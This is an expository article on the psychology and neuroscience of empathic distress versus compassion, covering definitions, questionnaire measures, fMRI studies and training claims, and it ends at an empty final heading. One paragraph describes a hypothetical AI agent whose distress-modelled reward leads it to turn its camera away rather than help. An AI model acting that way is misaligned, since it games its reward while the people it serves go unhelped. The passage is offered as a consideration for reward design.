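# Empathic distress and compassion as responses to another's suffering

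## Two responses to another's suffering

People may respond to another's suffering with empathic distress or compassion. In empathic distress, a person takes on the suffering and wants relief from the bad feeling, often by getting away. In compassion, a person feels warm concern for the sufferer and wants the suffering to end for the sufferer's sake. Psychologists have treated the two as separate emotions since the 1980s. Neuroscientists later began to look for them in the brain, and some researchers now ask which, if either, an artificial agent's reward signals should resemble.

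Suppose a nurse is changing the dressing on a badly burned arm, and the patient cries out each time the gauze lifts. The nurse's stomach tightens. She works faster than she should, avoids the patient's eyes, and finds a reason to leave the room once the dressing is on. The next morning the same patient cries out just as much, but the nurse mostly feels tenderness. She slows down, gives a warning before each pull, and afterwards asks the doctor about stronger pain relief. The patient's pain affected her on both mornings, but on the first her attention was on her own state, and on the second it was on the patient's.

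### Five terms

Emotional contagion, which is catching another person's feeling without separating it from one's own, doesn't count as empathy. *The empathic brain* (de Vignemont and Singer, 2006) gives the example of a baby who starts to cry because other babies are crying, and who need not know that the distress came from them. Adults catch feelings too, often without noticing, and *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) includes pupil size and stress hormones among the things that spread this way. A caught feeling is as pleasant or unpleasant as the original, but since the person who catches it doesn't connect it with anybody else, it gives her no reason to help them. A nurse who has absorbed the mood of a frightened ward may go home on edge without realizing that the feeling came from her patients.

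Empathy is sharing another's feeling while knowing that the feeling began in the other person. De Vignemont and Singer's definition has four conditions:

1. The person is in an affective state, meaning that she feels something.
2. Her state is isomorphic to the other person's, meaning that it has the same form.
3. Observing or imagining the other person's state brought hers about.
4. She knows that the other person is the source of it.

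The conditions separate empathy from similar states. A woman who can tell that a colleague is anxious, but feels no anxiety herself, does not meet condition 1. A man who feels sorry for a jealous friend without being jealous does not meet condition 2, and the crying baby does not meet condition 4. Empathy in this sense can be pleasant, because people share joy as well as pain. De Vignemont and Singer leave open how close the match in condition 2 has to be. A nurse who feels dread while her patient feels pain is empathising if it is enough for both feelings to be negative, but if the match has to be closer, she is having a reaction of her own.

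Researchers disagree about what empathy moves a person to do. De Vignemont and Singer propose that the motivation to cooperate and help originates in empathy. The developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg (2000) holds that pure empathy is not directed at the other person, and that further thought usually turns it into concern, distress, or a mixture in which the two may alternate.

Empathic distress is an aversive, self-focused reaction to another's suffering, with a wish to escape it. It usually leads to withdrawal, but Eisenberg notes that a distressed person will help when helping is the easiest way to end her own discomfort. For example, a nurse who can't leave the room may fetch morphine to stop a patient's screaming. An observer could not tell from her help alone whether she felt distress or compassion, and this matters for every experiment on the subject.

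Compassion is warm concern for a sufferer with a wish to relieve the suffering. Like empathic distress, it is the onlooker's own feeling, and it doesn't require sharing what the sufferer feels. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the social psychologist Daniel Batson (2009) distinguishes feeling *as* another person feels from feeling *for* that person. He gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom people feel concern even though the victim feels nothing they could share.

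It is less clear that compassion is pleasant than popular accounts suggest. Klimecki and Singer (2015), in *Compassion*, associate it with positive feelings such as love, while Eisenberg describes the corresponding state as sorrow or concern. Singer includes sorrow in the definition but reports positive emotion in the experimental results. "Warm" is probably a safer word than "pleasant", since a person can feel tenderly toward someone while being sad about them.

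Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, intends or feels. It provides knowledge, which does not belong to one person as a feeling does and is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It also does not push a person toward helping. Batson points out that a chess player or a negotiator imagines the opponent's position in order to beat the opponent. *Antecedents, Correlates, and Sequelae of Children’s Empathy-related and Prosocial Responding* (Eisenberg, 2017) summarises a study of Brazilian adolescents by Eisenberg and two colleagues, in which the ability to take another's perspective affected helpful behaviour only indirectly, through sympathy and moral reasoning. People can also differ in theory of mind separately from how much they share others' feelings. According to Singer, people with psychopathy understand others' mental states normally but share their feelings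 less. Autistic people show the reverse pattern once researchers allow for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions.

### The same things under other names

Much of the evidence comes from researchers who use other terms for these states, one of which is easy to misread. The psychologist Mark Davis wrote the standard questionnaire on the subject, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. His terms, Batson's and Eisenberg's correspond roughly to Singer's as follows.

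| What it is | Davis | Batson | Eisenberg | Singer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversive, self-focused reaction | personal distress | personal distress | personal distress | empathic distress |
| Warm concern for the sufferer | empathic concern | empathic concern, or just "empathy" | sympathy | compassion |
| Sharing the feeling | no separate scale | feeling as another feels | empathy | empathy |
| Understanding the other's mind | perspective taking | imagining how the other feels | perspective taking | theory of mind |

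Researchers use "empathy" in different senses. Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade (1987), in *Distress and empathy*, classed feeling alarmed, upset and troubled as distress, and feeling sympathetic, tender and softhearted as empathy. Singer calls the second response compassion. The claim that empathy makes people help is therefore well supported in Batson's sense of the word but doubtful in Singer's. Batson later listed eight things called empathy, including both distress at another's suffering and concern for the sufferer (the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy reproduces the list).

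Even where the terms match, they may not refer to quite the same thing. Eisenberg's example of personal distress is someone who becomes anxious at the sight of a sad person. Because anxiety is not sadness, this onlooker does not, strictly speaking, share the other's feeling. In Singer's empathic distress, by contrast, the other's suffering has become the onlooker's own burden. Davis's scale includes the item "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me", quoted on Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page, and a person could agree with that without having any sufferer in mind.

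Eisenberg grants that sympathy and compassion overlap heavily but notes that sympathy may come without any wish to help, whereas many researchers include that wish in the definition of compassion. Under that definition, finding that compassionate people want to help would not be a discovery. Batson avoids the problem by separating the emotion from the motive. He treats empathic concern as a feeling, and the claim that it produces a motive to benefit the other person as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

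Researchers have not agreed on the definitions. De Vignemont and Singer wrote that there are probably nearly as many definitions of empathy as people working on it, and nineteen years later Singer still found no single definition for any of the main terms. She calls her own choice of definitions pragmatic.

### The two-pathway model

The best-known account of how the states are related comes from Singer and the psychologist Olga Klimecki. Singer traces it to *Empathy and compassion* (Singer and Klimecki-Lenz, 2014; Klimecki appears under both surnames), but its diagram comes from an earlier book chapter the two wrote on pathological altruism. In the version they reprinted in 2015, empathy with suffering leads to either compassion or empathic distress. Compassion is accompanied by feelings about the other person, love, good health and a motive to help, while empathic distress is accompanied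 by feelings about oneself, stress, burnout and a motive to withdraw.

Eisenberg had already drawn much the same distinction. In her view, people become distressed when the shared feeling grows too strong to manage, and are likely to feel sympathy when they can keep it moderate. In her 2017 talk she added that circumstances also matter, such as how much helping would demand of a person and how threatened that person is. Klimecki and Singer contributed the brain imaging and the claim about training.

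Some of the evidence for separating the two responses came from an experiment on one man. Singer's group scanned Matthieu Ricard, a former molecular biologist who had become a Buddhist monk, while he imagined neglected orphanage children he had seen in a documentary the day before. When he meditated on compassion, activity rose in regions that respond to reward, and he reported warmth and a wish for the children's relief. When asked only to resonate with their pain, he showed activity in regions that respond to the pain of others and reported severe distress, which lifted only when he returned to compassion. He thus had both responses to the same suffering. But he was one person with an extraordinary amount of meditation practice, and he later co-authored one of the group's training studies. The result justified larger studies, but it is weak evidence without them.

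Singer revised the model in 2025. The earlier diagram did not explain why people differ in which branch they take. In the revised version, seeing someone suffer normally produces a healthy empathic response, which is unpleasant but manageable. When that response grows excessive, the distinction between self and other blurs, and empathy turns into empathic distress. Compassion is now a separate response to seeing suffering rather than a branch of empathy, and it draws on an old system for care and affiliation. Singer writes that empathy still usually comes first in untrained people, but that an expert such as Ricard can go straight to compassion. This brings her closer to Batson, who had already argued that people can feel for someone without first feeling as that person feels.

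The blurring of self and other had also been described before 2025. Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, described empathic distress as sharing suffering almost as if it were happening to oneself. Preckel, Kanske and Singer (2017), in *On the interaction of social affect and cognition*, described how, when the self-other distinction fails, people project their own state onto others or let others' states influence their judgments about themselves. In 2025, the blurring became part of the definition of distress and was treated as what turns empathy into distress.

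Under condition 4 of the 2006 definition, a person who has lost track of whose feeling it is no longer has empathy but emotional contagion. Empathic distress then looks like contagion reached through empathy. That description does not seem to fit the nurse, who knows perfectly well whose arm is burned. "Blurring" must mean something weaker than confusion, perhaps that the patient's pain has started to affect her as a problem of her own, and blurring in that weaker sense needs a measure.

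Other researchers have linked overlap between self and other to helping. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that sympathy makes people feel at one with the sufferer, so that in helping they partly help themselves. Eisenberg doubted that their measures, which included choosing between pictures of circles drawn closer together or further apart, captured real merging, and thought they might reflect closeness or concern instead. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in an exchange beneath Batson's essay, held that the other's situation becomes partly one's own and that this is how empathy produces altruism. In Singer's model, the same overlap comes before withdrawal. Both accounts can be right only if feeling close to someone is different from losing track of whose pain it is. That seems likely, though the word "overlap" covers both.

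The model is really four claims, and they can fail separately.

1. Empathic distress and compassion are different feelings. The first is negative and about oneself, and the second is warm and about the sufferer.
2. They rest on different brain systems. Shared pain involves the anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex, and compassion involves regions that also respond to reward and affiliation, among them the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex.
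3. They lead to different behaviour. Distressed people withdraw, and compassionate people help.
4. People can learn to respond with compassion where they would have felt distress. Klimecki and Singer's main support is a study that trained the same people first in empathy and then in compassion.

Two emotions can feel different and still depend on largely the same parts of the brain. Even if they depend on different parts, they can lead to the same amount of help when the people who feel distress cannot leave the room. Training could also raise the warmth that people report on a rating scale without changing what they do on a ward. Singer goes beyond the four claims by arguing that exhaustion among carers, usually called "compassion fatigue", should be called "empathic distress fatigue" because compassion protects against it. She infers this from the brain and training studies, so her argument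 depends on their findings.

The distinction also applies to artificial agents. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes builds his account of social reward on the idea of a steering system, the part of a brain or brain-like artificial agent that sends the built-in reward signals from which the rest learns. If those signals are modeled on empathic distress, the agent loses reward for as long as it perceives someone suffering, and it can stop the loss as surely by turning its camera to the wall as by helping. If they are modeled on compassion, the agent gains reward when the person's suffering is relieved, so it has a reason to keep looking.

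## How researchers measure concern separately from distress

To test whether compassion makes people help, researchers need a measure of compassion other than the helping itself. They have tried questionnaires about how people usually react, people's ratings of their feelings in the moment, facial and bodily signs, and video tasks. None of these separates concern cleanly from distress, mostly because people who feel warm concern for a sufferer are often upset as well.

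### The Interpersonal Reactivity Index

The standard questionnaire comes from *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy* (Davis, 1980), in which students rated how well each of 28 statements described them, from 0 to 4. The statements form four scales of seven: empathic concern, personal distress, perspective taking and fantasy (a tendency to get absorbed in fictional characters). One concern item is "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". One distress item is "I tend to lose control during emergencies". Some statements are reverse-scored, meaning the scorer subtracts the answer from 4. For example, a student who marks 1 for remaining calm when she sees someone get hurt gets 3 points for distress. Each scale runs from 0 to 28.

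Among more than 1,100 students, concern and distress correlated at .11 in men and .01 in women. Even at .11, one score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other, so a person can score high on both or low on both. Students who said they often took other people's point of view tended to score higher on concern (correlations of .33 in men and .30 in women) and lower on distress (−.16 and −.29).

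The near-zero correlation may overstate how separate the two feelings are, because the two scales cover different situations. Only two of the seven distress statements mention another person in trouble, and the other five are about emergencies and tense or emotional situations in general. The concern statements are mostly about unfairness, misfortune and being soft-hearted. A paramedic who stays calm at a car crash and then goes home miserable about the children in it would get a low distress score. Scales like these could correlate weakly even if everyone who felt concern for a sufferer felt distress at the same moment.

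Davis wrote the item "Other people's misfortunes do not usually disturb me a great deal" to measure distress, but students' answers to it correlated with their answers about concern, so he put it in the concern scale with its scoring reversed. A person who is disturbed by others' misfortunes therefore scores higher on concern. Among men, answers to the item about feeling helpless in a very emotional situation correlated about equally with both scales.

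Critics of the index have mostly looked at its factor structure. Factor analysis estimates how many underlying scores would account for people's answers by grouping answers that rise and fall together. Davis found the same four groups in men and women. Many later researchers merged concern and distress into "affective empathy" and the other two scales into "cognitive empathy". Chrysikou and Thompson (2016), in *Assessing Cognitive and Affective Empathy Through the Interpersonal Reactivity Index*, tested that two-part version and found that it fitted the data poorly, while Davis's four scales held up.

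The scales have held up less well elsewhere. *How does dispositional mindfulness foster prosocial behavior?* (2024) compared Chinese and Indonesian participants and reported a fit of 0.67 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. In a Chinese university sample, *Cognitive and existential-motivational pathways from empathy to prosocial behavior* (2026) also found that the four-scale structure fitted less well than the study's other instruments. A more basic problem is that answers within a single scale may not agree with each other. Researchers measure this agreement with Cronbach's alpha and usually want about .70. *The Role of Empathy in Alcohol Use of Bullying Perpetrators and Victims* (2023) reported .378 for distress and .115 for concern in a sample of adolescents, so the seven concern items were hardly measuring one thing.

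### Newer compassion scales

Some newer compassion scales count the ability to tolerate distress as part of compassion. *Sussex-Oxford Compassion Scales (SOCS)* (2025) describes a 20-item questionnaire with five parts. Chems-Maarif, Cavanagh and colleagues, in *Development and Validation of the Brief Sussex–Oxford Compassion Scales*, cut it to five items covering the same parts: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person, tolerating distress, and wanting to help. Someone who feels great tenderness but can't bear the feeling therefore gets a lower compassion score. If a study using this scale finds that compassionate people cope better with distress, that is partly because of how the scale defines compassion.

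*Compassion Questionnaires Revised* (2025) treats compassion as a set of skills. It removes anything related to mindfulness and no longer ties compassion to the idea that everyone suffers, on the ground that research has not supported the link. Two current scales therefore disagree about whether that idea, one of five parts of compassion in the other scale, belongs in the concept.

Shared format may also account for some of the correlation between these scales. In *Assessing compassionate abilities* (2025), which tested an Italian translation of another questionnaire, compassion for others correlated at .43 with a separate measure of empathy. It correlated at .49 with self-compassion when the items came from the same questionnaire, but at −.05 when self-compassion was measured with a different scale.

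The label on a measure can also mislead. *Associations Between Hospice Care Duties and Compassion Fatigue Among Nurses in Korea* (2026) measured "compassion fatigue" with ten items on secondary traumatic stress, because the questionnaire it used has no scale for compassion fatigue. Singer would say that the study was right to measure distress and should only have called it something other than compassion fatigue.

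### Rating a feeling as it happens

To measure what people felt at a particular moment, rather than how they usually respond, many researchers follow Batson and have them rate a list of adjectives. In *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, a randomised trial about parents of children with cancer, participants rated eight distress words from 1 to 7: alarmed, grieved, troubled, distressed, upset, disturbed, worried and perturbed. A second set of words measured concern. Ratings within each set were consistent, with alphas of .84 for distress and .80 for concern, and earlier analyses had sorted the words into the same two groups.

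Ratings of distress and concern are hard to separate because they tend to rise together. A story about a badly burned child will raise the same listener's ratings of both "upset" and "compassionate", and a listener who usually gives high ratings will mark both high whatever she feels.

A researcher can subtract the distress rating from the concern rating to see which feeling is stronger. But a person who rates concern at 6 and distress at 5 then gets the same score as one who rates them at 3 and 2, even though the first person feels both much more strongly. Alternatively, the researcher can use regression to test whether concern predicts helping among people who are equally distressed. This keeps more of the information, but it needs large samples when the two ratings are strongly correlated. If they correlate at .7, the variance of each estimate is about twice what it would be if they were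 uncorrelated.

Some studies avoid the problem by measuring the two feelings with different instruments, but this makes the scores harder to compare. In *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes in education* (2026), people who had chatted with a language model rated five compassion words on a seven-point scale, but reported distress on a five-point scale, using five items adapted from Davis's questionnaire. If one score changed and the other did not, the difference might come from the feelings themselves or from how they were measured.

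One of those five compassion words was "moved". *Empathic Concern Is Part of a More General Communal Emotion* argues that concern for someone in need is part of a broader emotion that people feel when closeness suddenly grows, which English speakers call being moved or touched. People feel this at weddings and airport reunions, where nobody is suffering. Davis's concern scale has the same weakness, because one of its items is about being touched by things one sees happen.

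### Signs in the face and body

When rating their feelings, people can mark the words they think a decent person would mark, and young children may not be able to use rating scales at all. Eisenberg's group therefore recorded heart rate, skin conductance and facial expression while people watched others in trouble. The heart tends to slow when a person attends to something outside herself, so the researchers read slowing as a sign of sympathy. Sweating increases with arousal and makes the skin conduct electricity better, so they read high skin conductance as a sign of distress, in line with Eisenberg's account of how distress arises. Coders also separated attentive, concerned or sad facial expressions from fearful or tense ones.

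Some of these signs predicted helping better than others. In a 1989 study that Klimecki and Singer cite, Eisenberg and colleagues found that children whose faces showed distress helped less. Heart-rate slowing was associated with more willingness to help. Adults who reported sympathy also tended to be readier to help, but children's own reports of sympathy and distress predicted their behavior poorly, and less well than their facial expressions did.

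None of these signs is specific to one feeling. Heart rate also slows when people watch an interesting film about volcanoes. Skin conductance rises with excitement or anger as much as with fear, and it doesn't show whether a person is aroused on her own account or the sufferer's. Facial expression comes closest to showing what kind of feeling a person has, but people learn to control their faces as they grow up.

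### Video tasks

The Socio-affective Video Task, from Singer's group, uses short documentary clips, some of people in distress and others of everyday scenes. Viewers rate their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings separately, so they can report warmth and unpleasantness at once. Researchers compare responses to the two kinds of clips to estimate how much of a reaction is due to the suffering.

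The task has no rating for concern. A positive rating may mean tenderness toward the person in the clip, or just a good mood. In one training study that Klimecki and Singer describe, compassion training raised positive ratings for the everyday clips as well as the distressing ones, which suggests that some of the gain was not a response to suffering. The negative rating is just as ambiguous, because a viewer who is deeply sorry for an injured man and one who only wants the clip to end can give the same number.

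The EmpaToM, which Philipp Kanske, Singer and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds a measure of how well viewers understand what others are thinking. The viewer watches a clip of about 15 seconds in which a speaker describes a neutral or painful episode from their own life. The viewer then rates their own feelings, from negative to positive, and their compassion for the speaker. Next comes a multiple-choice question that requires either working out what the speaker was thinking or only factual reasoning. From one set of clips, researchers get scores for sharing feelings (how much worse the viewer feels after painful stories than neutral ones), compassion, and theory of mind.

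This method separates feeling from understanding very well, because a question about what someone thinks has a right answer. It is weaker at separating concern from distress. The viewer rates her mood on a single scale from negative to positive, so she can't report tenderness and sorrow together. She also isn't asked whether she wanted to get away, so a drop in mood could be healthy empathy or the beginning of distress. The compassion score depends on what she takes the word to mean.

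### Do the scores separate, and do they predict anything?

In *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016) made a well-known statistical case for separating concern from shared feeling. They wrote a questionnaire, the Empathy Index, about feeling what one believes others are feeling, and gave it alongside a measure of concern. In factor analyses, the empathy items and the concern items consistently fell into different groups. Concern also predicted cooperative and altruistic behaviour, while empathy either did not predict it or predicted less of it.

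Murphy, Costello and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Is Empathic Contagion Helpful or Harmful?*, gave the same index to 389 adults and found a different structure. People who readily caught others' enjoyable feelings also scored high on sympathetic caring and well-being. Catching unpleasant feelings was not associated with caring, but was associated with emotional distress and features of personality disorder. This fits the claim that distress and concern are separate, but is hard to reconcile with any account that treats sharing feelings as a single thing. The results do not show whether people who catch unpleasant feelings react to others in particular or are just easily upset, and Davis's distress scale has the same limitation.

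Neither result shows that the questionnaires predict much. Vachon's *Development and validation of the affective and cognitive measure of empathy (ACME)* cites meta-analytic evidence that existing empathy measures predict only 1% of the variance in aggressive behaviour, a correlation of about .1. Aggression is not the opposite of helping, so concern might predict helping better. Volk, Brazil and Dane report that caring was the best predictor of helping in their research on adolescents. But the adolescents reported both their own caring and their own helping, and those who like to think of themselves as kind are likely to report more of both.

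A stronger test compares ratings with real donations. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) played 24 true stories of people in hardship to 57 adults, who could give up to $100 of their earnings to a charity helping each person. The participants also rated their distress and tenderness, how much they blamed the person, how much good they thought help would do, and how similar they felt to the person. In the group's earlier work, a weighted sum of such ratings strongly predicted donations. With 24 stories, researchers can compare each participant's reactions across stories, which reduces the effect of some people rating everything high.

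The sum also includes blame and similarity, so the result does not show that tenderness alone predicts giving. The researchers also left out people who said beforehand that they wouldn't donate, and in the 2021 trial participants gave these ratings after deciding how much to donate. Giving away $60 could lead someone to remember feeling more tender than they did. Ashar's group has also looked for patterns of brain activity that mark each of the two feelings, a measure that would not depend on what people say.

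### Two nurses with the same total

Suppose two nurses, Ruth and Gail, fill in Davis's questionnaire. Ruth scores 4 on four of the concern statements and 3 on the other three, for a total of 25. Gail scores 3 on two and 2 on the other five, for a total of 16. On distress, Ruth scores 9 and Gail scores 18. Their scores on the questionnaire's other two scales are the same.

| Scale | Ruth | Gail | Davis's average for women |
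|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | 18 | 18 | 18.0 |
| Fantasy | 19 | 19 | 18.8 |
| Empathic concern | 25 | 16 | 21.7 |
| Personal distress | 9 | 18 | 12.3 |
| Total | 71 | 71 | 70.7 |
| Concern plus distress | 34 | 34 | 34.0 |
| Total with distress reversed | 81 | 63 | 74.1 |

Both nurses score almost exactly average on the plain total, but published studies differ in how they score distress. *Factors associated with empathy among medical students* (2026) counted distress toward the total, which would make Ruth and Gail equally empathic. *The Dual-Path Analysis of the Effect of Difficult Nurse-Patient Relationship* (2026), a study of nurses, grouped concern and distress as "affective empathy", and Ruth and Gail would also be equal if those two scores were added. *Impact of group training on compassion, empathy, and stigmatizing thoughts* (2025) reversed the distress score because the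 training was meant to lower distress. With that scoring, Ruth is 18 points ahead.

If Jordan and colleagues are right, Ruth is more likely than Gail to give up something of her own for a patient. On Batson's and Singer's accounts, Gail is likely to help when she can't leave the room and to find a reason to go when she can. Ruth may also be better at seeing what a patient feels. In *Two facets of affective empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) report that people with more concern tend to recognise emotions better, while people with more distress tend to recognise them worse.

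These predictions are about averages, and questionnaires predict behaviour only weakly, so they are not a sound basis for choosing between two nurses. Gail's distress score also comes mostly from statements about emergencies and tense situations. If she works on a quiet hospice ward, it may do little to predict how she behaves with a dying patient.

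## Whether distress and compassion use different brain systems

In Klimecki and Singer's model, distress and compassion involve different parts of the brain, a claim that brain imaging can test. Most of the relevant research concerns physical pain, because experimenters can deliver mild pain safely and compare being hurt with seeing someone else hurt.

### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain work harder, oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds. The scanner records a single signal for each voxel, a cube of brain a few millimetres wide that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers compare two conditions, such as a painful shock and a harmless one, and call a region active if its signal is reliably higher in one of them.

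Four regions matter most here:

- The anterior insula is the front part of a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain.
- The anterior midcingulate cortex is on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Many papers call roughly the same area the dorsal anterior cingulate.
- The medial orbitofrontal cortex is on the underside of the frontal lobes, near the midline.
- The ventral striatum is deep inside the brain and responds to rewards such as food and money.

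In Klimecki and Singer's model, the insula and midcingulate go with shared pain, and the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum go with compassion.

### The experiments on shared pain

*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (Singer et al., 2004) reports the best-known experiment, which tested 16 couples. The woman lay in a scanner while her partner stayed in the same room. Either she received a painful shock or a signal showed that he was receiving one. Her anterior insula and the front of her cingulate cortex became active in both cases, and more so in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires. The regions that register where a pain is and what it feels like, including the sensorimotor cortex and the back of the insula, became active only when she was shocked. Singer's group concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain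 without its physical sensation.

Singer reports that later meta-analyses of such experiments identify the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate as a core network, which becomes active whether the sufferer is in the room, on video, in a story or only imagined. The review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* also describes some evidence of single neurons in the cingulate cortex that are active both when a person feels pain and when they perceive it in someone else.

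These results show that two regions are active in both situations. The further inferences that the onlooker is in a painlike state and that these regions produce empathic distress are both open to doubt.

### Why an active region does not identify a feeling

Inferring what someone feels from which brain region is active is called reverse inference. It is unreliable when the region is also active for many other reasons. Suppose researchers scan people in 100 situations, 10 of which involve sharing someone's pain. The insula is active in 9 of those 10, but also in 30 of the other 90, when people are startled, disgusted or concentrating hard. A researcher who took insula activity as a sign of shared pain would be wrong in 30 of 39 cases (77%).

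Those numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Krishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, cite an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the insula and this part of the cingulate were among the regions most often active, whatever the task. The cingulate region can respond even in people born unable to feel pain, and only a small minority of its neurons are related to pain. The review *The Anatomy of Suffering* lists arousal and attention among the other states that engage the two regions. Seeing a loved one hurt raises arousal and holds attention, so it could activate both regions even if the observer doesn't share the pain.

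The regions associated with compassion have the same problem. *Toward a Neuroscience of Compassion* (Ashar et al., 2016) points out that the striatum is active both when people feel compassion and when they enjoy a rival's misfortune. It also describes a study in which Arab and Jewish Israeli participants said they felt less compassion for suffering members of the other group than for their own. The study also measured activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is next to the medial orbitofrontal cortex and partly overlaps it. This region was equally active whichever group the sufferer belonged to, so its overall activity did not reflect how much compassion participants reported.

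Knowing that someone is suffering doesn't amount to concern for them. In *How We Know It Hurts*, researchers had people read stories about physical pain and emotional suffering. They warned that brain activity in response to such stories is only a first step toward empathy, since knowing whether someone is suffering is as useful to an interrogator as to a social worker.

### Comparing patterns instead of regions

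The pattern of activity across voxels in a scan can distinguish two responses that have the same average. Suppose four voxels in the insula have activity levels of 3, 1, 3 and 1 when a man burns his own hand, and 1, 3, 1 and 3 when he sees another person burned. The average is 2 both times, so a researcher who looks only at the average would see no difference. If she multiplies the levels by weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1 and adds the results, she gets 4 for his own burn and −4 for the other person's. Multivariate pattern analysis does this with many voxels, sometimes all those in the brain, and uses a computer to find the weights that best predict what people report.

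Krishnan and colleagues used this method to test whether seeing pain resembles feeling it. In one session, 28 adults rated the pain of heat on the forearm and foot. In another, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies, and rated how intense the experience was. Ratings were about equally high in both sessions. To measure the response to heat, the researchers used a set of weights that earlier studies had shown to track physical pain. For the pictures, they trained a new set on all but one participant, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for each participant.

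The heat weights gave a higher score for the hottest stimulus than for the mildest in every participant, but their scores did not rise with the severity of the pictured injuries. Scores from the picture weights rose with the severity of the injuries but not with the heat. Across about 104,000 voxels, the two sets of weights were practically uncorrelated (−.03). Within the parts of the insula and cingulate that were active in both sessions, they were negatively correlated (−.31 and −.41), although Singer's account suggests that the patterns in these regions would be similar.

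The regions that best predicted the response to pictures included the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, which Singer assigns to theory of mind. The task may partly explain this result, since imagining an injury requires thought as well as feeling. But Krishnan and colleagues asked participants to imagine the injury because earlier work suggested this would increase the overlap with physical pain. In a separate group of 15 people who only observed, both patterns still distinguished a shock from observed pain, though the picture pattern did so less strongly. The researchers also acknowledge that their method isn't designed to find what the two experiences have in common. Pictures of strangers' feet may also move people less than a partner in pain a few steps away.

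### Changing one pain to see whether the other changes

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *'I Feel Your Pain'*, the neuroscientist Claus Lamm and his colleagues gave participants a fake painkiller, which reduced the pain they reported from electric shocks. They also gave lower pain ratings when they watched another person being shocked. Activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate fell in both cases. This is stronger evidence than overlapping activity that feeling pain and responding to another's pain are connected, because a single intervention changed both.

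The effect of placebo painkillers does not settle what the two responses share. *The Anatomy of Suffering* notes that these placebos also affect stress and anxiety. A calmer person might be less troubled by anything unpleasant, including shocks given to her or to someone else.

Lamm's and Krishnan's seemingly conflicting results can both be right. Feeling pain and seeing it in someone else may share a general unpleasantness that a placebo reduces, while the activity that tracks the strength of each differs. In *The anatomy of empathy*, a review of human and animal research, Lockwood (2016) similarly concludes that responses to others' experiences can rely on both shared and separate brain activity. The amount of shared activity may also differ between people. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019)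 report that people known for costly altruism had more similar brain responses to their own distress and another's than other people did. This is hard to reconcile with the view that sharing another's distress mainly leads to withdrawal, although a comparison between groups cannot show that the similarity caused the altruism.

### Ashar's markers for care and distress

The pain experiments compare one's own pain with another's, so they do not test whether an onlooker's distress differs from her compassion. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Empathic care and distress*. In a brain scanner, 66 adults listened to true stories about people suffering hardship. The researchers also collected moment-by-moment ratings of empathic distress and "empathic care". They defined empathic care as a warm desire to affiliate, which is close to compassion but does not explicitly include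 a wish to relieve the suffering.

The researchers matched the ratings to the brain activity recorded at the same points in the stories. As in the study of heat and pictures, a computer found one set of voxel weights to predict care and another to predict distress. Multiplying a person's brain activity by a set of weights gave a predicted level of the feeling. The researchers call each set a marker, and they tested both on people whose scans were not used in training.

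The predictions correlated with those people's ratings at .59 for care and .63 for distress. This is a strong result for predicting a feeling in someone new, though it leaves more than half the variation unexplained. It also means that the brain activity that goes with each feeling is similar across people. Ashar told Medical News Today that people differ in when they feel care or distress, but use similar brain systems when they do.

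The researchers also used ratings from 200 other people to find out what else the two markers tracked. The markers related differently to eight further feelings, so they were not both simply measuring how upsetting a story was at a given moment, a possibility that their success in the earlier test had left open.

Care was more strongly associated with the ventral striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex, as Klimecki and Singer's model predicts. Distress was more strongly associated with premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and somatosensory cortex, which registers touch. The distress result fits the model poorly, because the anterior insula and midcingulate were not among the regions that distinguished the two feelings. In the 2004 experiment, somatosensory cortex was active only for the woman's own pain.

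The difference may come from the kind of suffering. In *How We Know It Hurts*, stories of physical pain engaged the insula and midcingulate more than stories of emotional suffering, which engaged the medial prefrontal cortex more. Hearing a life story of hardship might produce distress through different brain systems than knowing that one's partner is being shocked.

The markers for care and distress also overlap to some degree. The regions listed for each responded more to that feeling, but a region can respond to both. Andrews-Hanna and Wager reported from their group's early imaging results that tenderness and personal distress were both associated with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the system their model links to compassion. Larger donations were associated with activity in an overlapping area.

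Both markers also predicted how much of their earnings participants gave to charity. If distress only made people withdraw, we would not expect its marker to predict giving. But participants were in a scanner and could not easily escape the stories, so the result is weak evidence of what distressed people do when they can easily leave.

The study has two further limits. The markers were trained on people's ratings, so any confusion between care and distress in the ratings would carry over into the markers. The markers are also correlational, so they cannot establish which parts of the brain generate the two feelings. A voxel can get a large weight because its activity accompanies a feeling that another region produces. Robitzski's *This is Your Brain on Empathy*, a news article about the study, is therefore wrong to say that the study revealed exactly which parts generate the feelings.

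### Other maps of the same feelings

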